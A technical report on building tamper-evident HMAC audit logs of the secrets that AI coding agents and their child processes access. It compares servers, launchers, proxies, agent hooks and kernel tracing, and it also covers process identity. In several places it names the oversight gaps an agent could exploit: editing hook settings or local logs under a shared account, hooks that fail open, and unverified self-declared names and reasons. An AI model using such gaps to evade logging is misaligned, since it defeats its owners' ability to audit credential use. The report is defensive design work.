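# Append-only HMAC audit logs of the secrets that AI agents and their child processes access

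## Secrets, agents, child processes and HMAC

An audit log of secret access records which programs received which passwords and keys, and when. An AI agent is software in which a language model picks the next step and ordinary code carries it out. People who run agents particularly need such a log because agents often use their owners' credentials to deploy websites, query databases and publish code. If a database password leaks, the owner can use the log to find out which programs had it, but only if nobody has edited the log. HMAC, a cryptographic method from the 1990s, makes such edits detectable.

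In this report, a secret is a password, API key, token or private key that gives its holder access to something. For example, a database opens a connection for any program that sends the right password. An API key is a string that a program sends to an online service to identify the account making the call. A token does much the same job, usually for a shorter time.

### How an agent comes to run a command

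A language model produces text and cannot start a program by itself. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation describes how the company's Claude models use a Unix command line. The model returns a block of structured text that names a command, such as `ls *.py`. The developer's application runs that command in a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), collects the output and sends it back. The model then names another command or answers in words. The shell therefore belongs to the application, and the operating system treats it like any other program started by another program.

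The application keeps the same shell running between commands. Files, the working directory and environment variables persist, so a password that an early command puts in the shell's environment stays there until something removes it or the application restarts the shell.

Anthropic advises developers to log every command and its output, and to redact secrets from the output before the model receives it. But a logged command such as `./deploy.sh` doesn't show which passwords the script had when it ran.

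### What a child process inherits

A process is a running program, and the operating system gives each one a number. On Linux, a process usually starts another program in two steps. It first calls fork to make a copy of itself, called the child. The child then calls execve, which replaces the program it is running with a new one, according to the Linux man-pages' *execve(2)*. A process and all the processes it started, directly or through others, form a process tree.

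Each process also has an environment, a list of strings of the form `NAME=value`. Programs read settings from it, such as the user's home directory and preferred editor, and very often a password. According to *environ(7)* in the Linux man-pages, a child gets a copy of its parent's environment at the fork, and execve makes an environment available to the new program. Because the child has its own copy, deleting a variable in the parent afterwards doesn't remove it from the child. Unless somebody intervenes, the child gets every variable, including those it doesn't need. A user can set a variable for just one command by writing `NAME=value` in front of it, but any process that command starts will also inherit the variable.

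Security Boulevard's *Using Bedrock with Claude Code* (2026) describes an everyday case in which some customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reach its model through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service. They put their Amazon Web Services keys in the agent's settings file, which loads them into the agent's environment. Every shell command the agent runs and every add-on server it launches then inherits the keys. The agent needs them to reach its model, but a test script it runs gets them too, without needing them. If the owner set the permissions loosely, the keys give that script access to the entire cloud account.

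Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI can filter the environment variables that child processes inherit. Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, that strips recognized credentials from child processes while the parent keeps them for its own calls. Users generally have to switch it on. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a policy for its agent, Codex, under which a child can start with an empty environment or a trimmed one. Codex also has an automatic filter that removes variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. This filter would miss `DB_PASSWORD`, so the user would have to exclude that variable by hand or list the few variables that may pass.

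### The deploy.sh example

Suppose an agent has to publish a new version of a web application, which includes changing the database. A broker is a program that holds secrets, including the database password, and decides whether to release one to a process. The agent does not have the password, so it requests that the broker run a script, `deploy.sh`, with the password in the variable `DB_PASSWORD`. The broker approves the request and starts the script as process 4312. The script then starts `psql`, the command-line client for PostgreSQL, as process 4313, and a helper program that does not need the database as process 4314.

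```
broker
└─ 4312  deploy.sh    DB_PASSWORD from the broker
   ├─ 4313  psql      DB_PASSWORD inherited from 4312
   └─ 4314  helper    DB_PASSWORD inherited from 4312
```

SecretSpec, a command-line tool that supplies secrets to programs, lets the caller state a reason for access, as in `secretspec run --reason "deploying release 0.12" -- ./deploy.sh`. By default it refuses a coding agent that gives no reason, and it logs both the refusal and any later successful attempt.

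In this example, "the agent accessed the password" can refer to a grant, a delivery, or a use. The grant is the broker's decision that process 4312 may have the password. The delivery is the handover of the value, here by placing it in the environment of 4312. The use comes later, when `psql`, on the script's instructions, logs in to the database with the password.

Any of these can happen without the next. If `deploy.sh` turns out to be missing from the disk, the broker has granted the secret and delivered nothing. If the script stops with an error before it reaches `psql`, there is a delivery and no use. The helper is the awkward one. Process 4314 holds a working copy of the password although the broker never made a decision about it, and it could log in to the database an hour later without another word to the broker. (An agent may also come across a secret in some file, with no broker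 in the story at all.)

Logs blur these events, often because of a single field's name. In SecretSpec's published sample record, the action is "get", the secret is `DATABASE_URL` and the outcome is "found", which shows only that a lookup succeeded. NL Protocol's *Audit Trails*, which describes a scheme for handling secrets in agent systems, has a field named `secrets_used`. Its example lists a database password in that field, next to a note that the command finished with exit code 0 and printed 142 bytes. This record shows that the system looked up the password for a command and that the command ended normally. It doesn't establish that the command ever sent the password to a database, so `secrets_delivered` would have been a safer name.

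### Hash functions and HMAC

Suppose the broker now logs that it delivered `DB_PASSWORD` to process 4312. Anyone who can write to the log file can later change 4312 to another number, and the altered line will look as valid as the original.

A defense usually starts with a hash function. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) defines a hash function as one that maps a string of any length, up to some maximum, to a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. It is a cryptographic hash function, which means among other things that nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Changing one digit of a log line produces a completely different hash.

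A hash stored beside the line is still no protection against a deliberate edit, because SHA-256 is public and the person who edits the line can compute a fresh hash to match. HMAC brings in a key. It takes a key and a message and gives a short string, the tag, which only holders of the key can compute or check. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, specified it with one hash inside another, and in today's notation the formula reads:

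```
HMAC(K, M) = H( (K0 ⊕ opad) || H( (K0 ⊕ ipad) || M ) )
```

*H* is the hash function, *K* the key and *M* the message, here a log record. The two bars mean "followed by". The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. *K0* is the key brought to the length of the blocks in which the hash function processes its input. The constants ipad and opad (inner and outer pad) are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C, each repeated to fill a block. With SHA-256, whose blocks are 64 bytes long, and a 32-byte key, the calculation goes like this:

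1. Append 32 zero bytes to the key, which gives *K0*.
2. Combine *K0* with ipad, put the record after the result, and hash the whole. This is the inner hash, 32 bytes long.
3. Combine *K0* with opad, put the inner hash after the result, and hash again. The output is the tag, also 32 bytes long.

HMAC hashes twice because putting the key in front of the record and hashing once would allow forgery. SHA-256 processes its input block by block and outputs its final internal state. Someone who has the hash of a message and knows the input's length can therefore continue the calculation without knowing how the input began. With a single hash, that person could add text to the end of a record and produce a valid tag for the longer version without the key. The outer hash prevents this, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão explain. They put the strength of HMAC with SHA-256 against forgery at 128 bits, or roughly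 2^128 basic operations, which is far more than an attacker could perform. This protection assumes that the key is random and stays secret, and Krawczyk and colleagues count both among the essential ingredients.

All the current texts define HMAC with the same formula. The 1997 specification by Krawczyk and colleagues is RFC 2104, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and RFC 6151 later updated it. The US federal standard is *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008), known as FIPS 198-1, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST intends to withdraw that standard, though not because of any weakness in HMAC. *Proposed Withdrawal of FIPS 198-1, Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2025) explains that NIST wants the FIPS series for basic building blocks, whereas HMAC is a scheme built from one. The 2008 text also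 lacks the block sizes for SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions.

NIST decided in November 2022 to convert the standard into another kind of publication, according to its *Crypto Publication Review Project*. The replacement is the 2024 text by Sönmez Turan and Brandão, which NIST lists as an initial public draft and expects to finalize when it withdraws the standard. The draft changes little for someone building a log. It removes SHA-1 from the approved hash functions, adds four from the SHA-3 family, and calls for keys of at least 128 bits. SHA-256 with a random 256-bit key is a safe choice under both the standard and the draft.

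### What a tag proves, and to whom

To check a record, a verifier recomputes the tag from the record and the key and compares it with the stored tag. A match shows that someone who knew the key computed the tag over exactly this record.

A valid tag shows that someone with the key made it, but not who, because the broker and verifier hold the same key. Sönmez Turan and Brandão note that this assurance does not transfer to third parties, and contrast it with a digital signature, which its maker produces with a private key and anyone can check with the public key. An auditor who holds the log key and trusts everyone else who holds it can rely on the tags. The tags can't settle a dispute between the company that runs the broker and an outsider, because the company could have tagged any record. A valid tag also doesn't guarantee that the record is true. If a bug makes the broker write 4312 when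 the password went to 4310, the tag on that record will still be valid.

NL Protocol describes its records as "HMAC-signed" and states that anyone with read access can verify the log, but the verification code on the same page requires the signing key. Without that key, a reader can check only the plain SHA-256 hashes that link each record to the one before, and someone who rewrote the log could have recomputed them all.

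### Append-only, tamper-evident, tamper-proof

In an append-only log, new records go at the end and nobody changes or removes old ones. The operating system or a separate machine can enforce this rule, but often nothing does, and "append-only" means only that the logging program itself never changes or removes old records. SecretSpec appends each event to a file in the user's own directory that only that user can read. An agent running under the user's account would ordinarily have the same rights over that file as the user. The sample record has no HMAC tag, so an edit would leave no trace in the record itself. The tool also caps the file at 1 MiB, and its makers recommend forwarding the records to a central system if anyone needs a permanent history.

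HMAC can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that changes to it can be detected, but not tamper-proof, meaning that changes are impossible. It does not stop anyone from overwriting a record or deleting the file, and an edit is detected only when someone with the key checks the log. NL Protocol calls its log both "immutable" and tamper-evident, but the hashes and HMAC tags it describes make the log only tamper-evident.

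If each tag covers only its own record, changing 4312 to 4310 in the broker's log causes a tag mismatch, but deleting the whole line, including its tag, goes undetected because every remaining record still passes. A log of this kind therefore chains its tags, so that each one also covers the tag before it.

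## Choosing where to record access

A chain of tags protects only the records in it, so the log's builder must choose which program writes them. The builder can record an access in five places: a central server that holds the secrets, a launcher that starts commands with secrets in their environment, a proxy that adds the credential to outgoing requests, hooks inside the agent program, and tracing in the operating system's kernel. Each shows a different part of the access, and an agent can interfere with some much more easily than with others.

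### A central secrets server

HashiCorp's Vault is a server that stores secrets and releases them over an API. A client sends a request with a token that identifies the client and determines which policies apply. Vault checks those policies and returns either the secret or an error. According to HashiCorp's *Audit logging*, Vault sends an entry for each request and each response to its audit devices, which can be files, the system log or network sockets. A few endpoints are exempt, but they deal with running the server and don't return stored secrets. Auditing is off on a new Vault cluster until an administrator enables it.

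The request entry contains the secret's path, the policies that allowed the request, and the client's network address and port. The response entry repeats the request's ID. The two together are good evidence of a grant and of delivery to whichever client held the token. But HashiCorp's *Audit log entry schema* has no field for a process. If the broker fetches the database password from Vault and passes it to `deploy.sh`, Vault's entries identify the broker. The address may not even be the broker's, because a load balancer or proxy in between can mask it. (The entries also contain HMAC values, but Vault uses these to hide sensitive strings, not to authenticate the log.)

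Amazon Web Services (AWS) stores secrets in Secrets Manager and logs API calls in CloudTrail. According to AWS, CloudTrail records every Secrets Manager call, including each retrieval of a secret. The console shows the last 90 days of events, and customers who want a longer record have to set up delivery to a storage bucket. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents* lists the caller's cloud identity, source address, request parameters and any error among the fields in a record. CloudTrail omits the response for read-only calls, so the record doesn't contain the secret's value, and a reader can tell that a retrieval succeeded because the record shows no error. Some events arrive late and include the reason for the delay.

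An agent on a laptop can't edit a log on someone else's server unless its credentials include administrative rights there, but it can influence how its requests look. Identity can't distinguish two programs that share a token, and the client supplies the user-agent string. The remedy is to give each agent its own token. HashiCorp's *Best practices for audit logging* also recommends alerts for any change to the audit configuration.

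### A launcher that injects secrets into a command

secretctl is a command-line tool with an encrypted store on the user's own machine. Agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside tools. secretctl's *How Security Works* describes what happens to a secret:

1. The agent names a command and the secrets it needs.
2. secretctl checks the command against its policy.
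3. It starts the command with the secrets in environment variables.
4. It masks any secret values it finds in the output, then returns the output and exit code to the agent.

According to secretctl's *Security Model (AI-Safe Access)*, the command receives the secret's value but the agent does not. In an example from secretctl's *Running Commands with Secrets*, the tool starts `./deploy.sh` with a deployment token and two AWS keys, which the shell that called secretctl does not have. Pulumi, an infrastructure company whose `pulumi env run` command works the same way, warns that child processes can access the secrets too.

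secretctl's masking isn't reliable enough to rule out that the agent saw a secret. The tool's two security pages contradict each other about whether it masks Base64-encoded values. Someone investigating a leak should therefore include the agent among the programs that may have seen any secret delivered to its commands.

secretctl logs the operation, a hash of the secret's name, the time, the result and whether the request came from the command line, the desktop app or an agent. It chains these records with HMAC. SecretSpec's log, which has no HMAC tags, contains more about each access. For a `run`, SecretSpec's *Audit Logging* specifies the names of the secrets, the program without its arguments, and the outcome "started". Since the program receives its environment when it starts, "started" is evidence of delivery, whereas the "found" of a simple lookup is not. Neither tool lists a process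 number among its fields, and neither records what the command does with the secret afterwards.

SecretSpec's records also contain several kinds of information about who requested a secret, and some are more trustworthy than others. The tool records the operating system user and detects the coding agent with a library that recognizes Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and others. The "caller" field holds whatever information the calling software supplies about itself and, according to SecretSpec, is not an authenticated identity.

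The reason for access is free text. When SecretSpec refuses an agent for giving no reason, the error message includes instructions for supplying one. In the published example, Claude Code then tries again with "run the test suite before opening a PR". The reason helps a person reading the log connect an access with a task, but nothing checks whether it's true. If it comes from the environment variable `SECRETSPEC_REASON`, every access in that environment may have the same reason. By default, only agents that the library detects must give a reason. Setting `require_reason = true` extends this requirement to every caller.

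SecretSpec keeps its log settings in the user's own configuration, so a downloaded project can't switch the log off. The rule about reasons, however, is in the project's `secretspec.toml`, which a coding agent working on the project can often edit, so the owner should review changes to it. An agent running under the user's account can usually edit the log file too. If SecretSpec fails to write a record, it prints a warning and releases the secret anyway.

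### A proxy that adds the credential

With a proxy, the secret goes to the service without passing through the agent's process tree. In AgentSecrets (2026), the agent sends the proxy a request that contains a credential's name instead of its value. The proxy checks that the destination is on a list of allowed domains, fetches the value from the operating system's keychain, adds it to the request and forwards the request over HTTPS. If the response contains the value, the proxy removes it before passing the response to the agent.

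A proxy can record use, which neither a server nor a launcher can. A sample line in the AgentSecrets log shows a GET request to Stripe's balance endpoint with `STRIPE_KEY`, status 200, in 245 milliseconds, so the proxy presented the key and Stripe responded. The proxy also granted access, but there was no delivery in the sense used here, because no process that asked for the secret ever held it.

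AgentSecrets can also launch a child process with secret values in its environment, using `agentsecrets env -- <command>`. If the child then contacts a service directly, the proxy has no request to log.

Aegis is a similar local proxy that logs both allowed and blocked requests in a SQLite database. According to its documentation, any process on the machine can use any credential unless agents are authenticated. An administrator can require a token from each agent and limit which credentials the token gives access to. AgentSecrets distinguishes anonymous callers, callers that declare a name, and callers with an issued token, which it verifies on every call. Declared names are unverified, so an audit log should rely on issued tokens. The agent still chooses its requests, within the proxy's rules, and could edit the log if the proxy ran under the agent's account. Running the proxy under a separate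 account prevents the agent from editing the log.

Both tools handle HTTP. The `psql` client in the `deploy.sh` example uses PostgreSQL's own protocol, so neither proxy could log in on its behalf.

### Hooks inside the agent program

A hook is a program that the agent software runs at a fixed point in its work. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can run one before each shell command, pass it the full command and wait for permission to continue. Cursor's *Hooks* also describes a hook that runs before the agent reads a file and receives the file's path and full contents. Claude Code's *Hooks reference* lists events that trigger hooks before and after nearly every tool call. These events also occur for subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts, and include the subagent's ID.

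The hook runs before the agent acts and receives the requested action. A request to run `./deploy.sh` doesn't include the name `DB_PASSWORD`, even if the script uses it. Hooks are more informative about secrets in files. SafeDep's *Gryph*, an audit tool built on hooks, flags reads of `.env` files, `.pem` keys and the `.ssh` and `.aws` directories. Such a read can give the agent a secret that no broker granted. But if a script opens the same file, the file hook doesn't fire, because the agent made no file-read call.

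*13 million tool calls*, from the software company Elastic, reports 13 million events collected through Cursor's hooks on more than 1,100 machines in about two months. File reads outnumbered shell commands roughly four to one. Agents read `.env` files constantly because they contain connection settings, so a search for credential files mostly finds routine work. Elastic uses each machine's ordinary rate as a baseline and looks for departures from it.

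By default, Cursor lets the action proceed if the hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON. A missing record therefore doesn't prove that the agent never ran the command. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user described a command that ran because the hook that should have blocked it returned a malformed response. Cursor agreed in its reply that this is the wrong default for security hooks.

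The setting `failClosed: true` makes Cursor block the action instead. A log of secret access needs this setting, and the script also has to write its record before it returns a decision. Elastic's script returns "allow" before it writes the record, so that a full disk never holds up a developer, and Elastic accepts that a fault may lose a log line.

Hooks can also fail to run. Cursor's cloud agents sometimes begin with read-only turns in which hooks do not run. One of Elastic's scripts never started because its path contained a space. Elastic also found that Cursor read new hook settings only after a restart, although Cursor documents automatic reloading. Running a test command on each machine and checking the log for its record would catch both of the faults Elastic found.

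Whether an agent can change the hooks depends on where they are installed. A project's hook file is in the project directory, among the files the agent edits. Claude Code lets administrators install hooks that user settings can't disable, and Cursor has a system-wide location for hooks. But Elastic notes that a developer with administrator rights can still remove them, and that on macOS the owner of the local log file can change it before it reaches the central store. Elastic therefore treats it as a warning sign when a machine stays active but its events stop.

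### Tracing in the kernel

Programs on Linux go through the kernel to start a process, open a file or connect to another machine, so a recorder in the kernel also covers scripts that the agent software does not track. The recent tools for agents use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets a privileged user load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel checks each program for safety and runs it whenever a chosen event occurs.

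*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attaches eBPF programs to process starts, file opens and network connections. The tool builds a process tree from fork and execve events and drops events from processes outside it. It also captures the agent's exchanges with its model before encryption. It then links the model's answers to later system events, partly by checking which events follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds. On three developer tasks with Claude Code, tracing increased running time by 2.9% on average.

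The process tree misses work that an agent passes on through a file. For example, an agent might write a job for the system's scheduler, which starts it an hour later outside the agent's process tree. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this by labeling files that the agent writes and passing the label to any process that later opens them. In a test of a delayed job, the tool traced a network connection back to the exchange with the model that had caused it. The full tool slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8%. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels are wrong or missing, which matters if someone wants to use a label as evidence that an agent was responsible.

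*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows files in a similar way, without looking at the model's traffic. In a test, an agent's script wrote a file, another process renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script caused a third process to read it. The application's own trace did not record the last step, but Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs of each configuration. In a separate stress test, it increased running time by 0.2% to 3.5%. It does not cover memory-mapped files, which a program reads as if they were memory, or io_uring, a newer Linux interface for input and output.

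Kernel traces give only indirect evidence about secrets. Grants don't exist at the kernel level. A trace can show that a process read a file known to hold a secret, which amounts to a delivery, but none of the three papers describes recording the environment that a new process receives. A connection from `psql` to the database suggests a use, but it doesn't show which password `psql` sent or whether the database accepted it. However, an ordinary agent process can't alter the tracer. Cui and colleagues assume a trustworthy kernel and an agent without kernel privileges, so the agent must not run as root.

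### The five places compared

| Where | Grant | Delivery | Use | Who writes the record | What the agent could influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central server | Yes | To the client that asked | No | The server or cloud provider | The token it presents and its description of itself |
| Launcher | Yes | To the command, at its start | No | The launcher | The command and the reason; the log too, under a shared account |
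| Proxy | Yes | None, since the value stays out of the process | Yes, over HTTP | The proxy | The request and any declared name; the log too, under a shared account |
| Agent hooks | No | File reads by the agent itself | No | A script that the agent software starts | Often the hook settings, the script and the local log |
| Kernel tracing | No | Reads of known secret files | Connections only | A privileged tracer | The events, but not their records unless it has root |

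Now suppose that the broker in the `deploy.sh` example is a launcher that fetches `DB_PASSWORD` from Vault, and that the agent calls it from Cursor's shell. With a recorder in all five places, the deployment would leave roughly these records (the layout is simplified and the values are invented):

```
server    request   identity=broker path=secret/webapp/db allowed=true
server    response  same request ID, no error
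launcher  run       keys=[DB_PASSWORD] command=./deploy.sh
                    outcome=started reason="deploying release 0.12"
proxy     (nothing)
hook      shell     command="secretspec run --reason ... -- ./deploy.sh"
kernel    exec      4312 deploy.sh
kernel    exec      4313 psql     parent=4312
kernel    connect   4313 to the database server, port 5432
kernel    exec      4314 helper   parent=4312
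```

Only the server and launcher records identify the secret, but `psql` and the helper appear only in the kernel trace. Together, the launcher's record and the trace indicate that processes 4313 and 4314 probably inherited the password, though `deploy.sh` could have removed the variable before starting either of them. Only the database's own log could prove that the login succeeded.

### Choosing one place, or two

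The main log belongs in the program that releases the secret. That program has the secret's name, controls its release, and can fail closed by withholding the secret when it cannot write the record. A hook can block an action but usually lacks information about which secrets are involved, and the tracers described above only observe.

For a web API, a proxy is the best choice, because it records use and leaves no copy of the secret for child processes to inherit. A program such as `psql` needs the secret itself, so it requires a launcher. A central server makes sense when several machines share secrets, or when the agent runs under the developer's own account and could edit any log that account can write. Hooks are a poor choice for the main log, because if the hook script runs under that account, the agent's commands can usually read any log key that the script can.

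A second recording point is worth adding when it covers something the main one misses. For `deploy.sh`, kernel tracing adds the child processes to the launcher's record. On developers' laptops, hooks can add the agent's reads of `.env` files, which never involve a broker. HashiCorp advises enabling two audit devices, with at least one forwarding to a remote system. The second device guards against loss and outages, but it receives the same entries as the first, so it adds no new facts about the access.

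Two logs are useful together only if a reader can match their records, and timestamps alone aren't enough when two deployments run at once. A launcher that fetches secrets from Vault can store Vault's request ID in its own record. To let a reader match that record to a kernel trace, the launcher also has to store the process ID of the command it started. The documented records of secretctl and SecretSpec don't include this ID.

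## Tying an access to an agent and its child processes

A launcher's record that gives only "process 4312" as the recipient of `DB_PASSWORD` isn't much use a month later, because Linux may have reused that number. The record needs details that still identify the process after it has exited, and its reader needs to know whether those details came from the operating system or from the caller.

### Process numbers and start times

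Linux assigns process IDs (PIDs) up to a limit of at most 2^22, about 4.2 million, then reuses low numbers that have become free. Boccassi (2024), in *PID FDs*, points out that any program can speed up this cycle because starting processes requires no privileges, and cites two security flaws from 2019 that involved reused PIDs.

The usual remedy is to store the process's start time beside its number. Two processes with the same number will almost never have the same start time, but a broker can still record the wrong start time. Suppose it learns that process 4312 has asked for a secret and then looks up when 4312 started. If the process exits in between and another gets its number, the broker records the new process's start time. Boccassi therefore treats start times as only a mitigation. A launcher that started the process itself is less prone to this error, because Linux normally reserves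 a child's number until the parent collects its exit status.

Since version 5.3, Linux has also offered the pidfd, a handle that refers to one process and never to a later one with the same number. A broker can't log the pidfd itself, which exists only inside a running program, but it can log the pidfd's inode ID. *sd_pidfd_get_inode_id(3)*, a manual page from the service manager systemd, describes this 64-bit ID as a reliable way to identify a process for the current boot. On 32-bit machines, the ordinary call returns only 32 bits, which can repeat, and reading the full ID requires Linux 6.14. In a comment under LWN's *Unique randomized wide PIDs* (2025), a systemd developer suggests adding the boot ID, which makes the combination unique across restarts and machines. The record should also keep the process number so that readers can match it with other logs.

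### The process at the other end of a socket

A process usually requests a secret from a broker over a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine. The broker can get the process's ID, user and group from the kernel, instead of relying on the process to report them, by using the `SO_PEERCRED` option described in Linux man-pages' *unix(7)* (2026).

The kernel reports these credentials as they were when the connection began. A process can pass an open socket to another process or leave it to a child, so if process 4312 connects and 4314 later sends a request through the same socket, the broker still receives the credentials of 4312. To identify the actual sender, the broker can use `SO_PASSCRED` to request credentials with each message. An ordinary sender can then supply only its own process number, but a process with the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` capability can supply that of any existing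 process, so an agent should run without that capability.

Per-message credentials identify the process that sent a request, but any process that holds the socket could read the reply. A client should therefore open its socket with the close-on-exec flag, so that the programs it starts don't inherit the socket.

Both options return a plain process number, which has the reuse problem described above. Mikhalitsyn (2023), in *Add SCM_PIDFD and SO_PEERPIDFD*, proposed versions that return a pidfd, and Linux has had them since 6.5. The proposal quotes the systemd developer Lennart Poettering, who calls the plain number "racy" and "very hard to get right" for both authentication and logging. Before Linux 6.5, a client could send its own pidfd, but the receiver then had to verify that it belonged to the client.

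Agents run many commands that finish in a fraction of a second, and the kernel originally did not provide a pidfd, a stable handle to a process, if the process had already exited and been cleaned up. Brauner's *Merge patch series "net, pidfs"* removes this restriction, so a broker can get a pidfd even for such a client.

With the pidfd in hand, the broker can collect the other details:

1. Translate the pidfd into a process number.
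2. Read the process's start time, parent, executable and control group from `/proc`, the directory in which Linux presents information about running processes.
3. Translate the pidfd again. If the process has exited, discard the details from step 2, because they may belong to its successor.

### Parent, account, program and container

The parent's process ID connects `psql` to `deploy.sh`, but only if the recorder reads it before `deploy.sh` exits. When a parent exits, Linux assigns its surviving children to another process, often process 1. If `psql` outlives `deploy.sh`, a later lookup will no longer show that 4314 came from 4312. A recorder should therefore store the parent's process ID when the child starts.

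The user account is easy to obtain but often doesn't identify the agent. An agent on a laptop usually runs as the developer, so the agent, its scripts and the developer's own terminal share the same user ID. If each agent has a separate account, this field can identify the agent.

The executable looks like a better clue. envseal, a secret store for machines that run agents, authenticates the program that requests a secret instead of the user who runs it. The program's path alone is weak evidence, because someone may have replaced the file there. Hashing the file solves that problem, but two others remain.

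`deploy.sh` is a script, so for process 4312 the kernel reports the shell that interprets it, such as `/usr/bin/bash`. The shell's hash is the same for every script it runs, so the launcher has to record the script's own path and hash. The script should be in a directory where the agent can't change it after it is hashed and before it starts.

A process can also change programs without changing its number or start time, by calling `execve`. If process 4312 is running `deploy.sh` and the script ends with `exec psql`, process 4312 becomes `psql`. A pidfd doesn't reveal the change because it still refers to the same process. A kernel developer also warned in *Re: SO_PEERCRED and pidfd* (2020) that a process can make its executable link in `/proc` point to any file it can map into memory. The safest evidence of which program a process is running therefore comes from a launcher that checked the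 file and started it, combined with a kernel trace of any later `execve` calls.

A control group is a set of processes that the kernel manages together. New processes begin in their parent's group and stay in it when the parent exits. Container software and systemd normally give each container or service its own group, so a reader can use the group to identify the service a process belonged to. Boccassi reports that polkit, which decides whether Linux programs may perform privileged actions, can now base a rule on a process's systemd service. A launcher could start every deployment in a fresh control group and put the group's name in the record. However, the kernel lists a group's members by process number, so anyone reading the list has to guard against reused numbers. A process may also have a different number inside a container than on the host, and a broker on the host should log the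 host's number.

### Attested and declared identity

An identity detail is declared if the caller supplied it and attested if something else established it. SPIRE uses attested details to issue identities to running programs. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, each machine runs a SPIRE agent, which is a background service, not an AI agent. When a program requests an identity, the service gets the program's process ID from the kernel and uses it to look up the program's user, group and file path, or its service account if it runs in a Kubernetes cluster. The service compares these details with conditions that an administrator registered in advance and issues the matching identity.

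The log should keep this distinction. The access system Teleport does so when it issues such identities. Teleport's *Workload Attestation* lists the fields `unix.pid`, `unix.uid` and `unix.gid`, together with `unix.attested`, which indicates that the check took place. For a log of secret access, the main details divide as follows:

| Detail | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Process number | Kernel | Attested, but reusable |
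| pidfd inode ID and boot ID | Kernel | Attested and unique |
| User and group | Kernel | Attested as of the connection or message |
| Parent process | Kernel | Attested at the moment of reading |
| Executable path and hash | Kernel's link and the file on disk | Attested, with the weaknesses above |
| Control group or container | Kernel or container manager | Attested |
| Agent name, session, subagent ID | Calling software | Declared |
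| Reason for access | Agent | Declared |

The kernel can attest that process 4290 runs a certain program under a certain account, but not which agent, task or model is behind a request. If several subagents work inside one program, they share a process, and only the program can tell them apart. Running each agent under its own account or in its own control group ties it to something the kernel can attest. Where that isn't possible, a broker can issue each agent a token, as AgentSecrets does, and record which token each request used. Any process that obtains a token can present it, so the log should also include the attested process.

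### One delivery and three exposed processes

In the `deploy.sh` example, `psql` (4313) and the helper (4314) inherit `DB_PASSWORD` from process 4312, but the broker records only the delivery to 4312. If the password leaks and the owner searches the log for recipients, they will find only 4312.

The broker can't list 4313 and 4314 in its record, because they don't exist yet when it writes it. It can record that it used the environment, that child processes may inherit the value, and which control group the script started in. A recorder in the kernel can then add an entry for each descendant. Together the entries could look like this (the values are invented):

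```
delivery   id=d-81  secret=DB_PASSWORD  via=environment  inheritable=yes
           process=4312  boot=7c1e  inode=90233  group=deploy-81
           program=/usr/bin/bash  script=/srv/app/deploy.sh
exposure   delivery=d-81  process=4313  boot=7c1e  inode=90234
           parent=4312  group=deploy-81  program=/usr/bin/psql
           variable_present=yes
exposure   delivery=d-81  process=4314  boot=7c1e  inode=90235
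           parent=4312  group=deploy-81  program=/srv/app/helper
           variable_present=yes
```

An exposure means that the process could have read the password, but doesn't show that it did. It is different from a grant or a delivery by the broker. Both kinds of entry should also name the program that wrote them, since the broker's record and the kernel trace can fail independently.

A privileged recorder can fill in `variable_present` by inspecting the environment a process starts with and storing only the variables' names. A "yes" is good evidence that the process was exposed to the secret if the script has not replaced the value, but a "no" is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because `deploy.sh` could have removed `DB_PASSWORD` from the environment and passed the same value in a file or under another name. Without a kernel recorder, the reader has to assume that the single delivery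 exposed the secret to process 4312 and every process it started.

systemd offers services a way to receive secrets that reduces inheritance. As the systemd documentation explains, the service finds each credential as a file in a private directory, and the kernel checks every access to it. The environment contains only the directory's path. A helper running under the service's account could still open the file, but it would have to do so itself, and a kernel trace can record that.

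### What tsafe records about a command

tsafe is a command-line secret store that can also start commands for agents through an MCP server. In version 0.1.0 of the tsafe server, the agent sends a command, its arguments and the names of the secrets it needs. The server refuses wildcards and any name outside its configured scope. It then starts the command with the secrets in its environment, waits up to 60 seconds by default, and writes one record afterwards. For a successful deployment, the main fields would be:

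```
operation      mcp.run
status         success
host           mcp:cursor:4290
pid            4301
tool           tsafe_run
injected_keys  [DB_PASSWORD]
exit_code      0
duration_ms    18400
```

tsafe's *audit.rs* defines `pid` as the process ID of the server that wrote the entry, so 4301 identifies the server, although a reader could easily mistake it for the deployment script's ID. The server has the command's process ID and uses it to stop a command that runs too long, but it logs neither that ID nor the command itself. This record therefore shows that some command received `DB_PASSWORD`, ran for 18.4 seconds and ended normally.

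The `host` label is only a declaration, because whoever configures the server can set it to any text with the `--audit-source` option. Without that option, tsafe writes `mcp:unknown:` followed by the server's own process number.

The field `injected_keys` also needs care, because its contents don't always match its name:

- If the server refuses a request, it still lists the requested names there. The record has status "failure", no exit code and no duration, and nothing reached a command.
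- If the program can't start, the record has a duration and a message about the failed start. Again there was no delivery.
- If the command exceeds its time limit, the status is also "failure", but the command did receive the secrets. Only the message distinguishes this case from a failed start.

On a timeout, the server kills the command but not the processes it started, so `deploy.sh` would end while the helper might continue with the password. The server also adds the requested secrets to its own environment instead of starting from an empty one, so any other credential there also reaches the command, without appearing in `injected_keys`.

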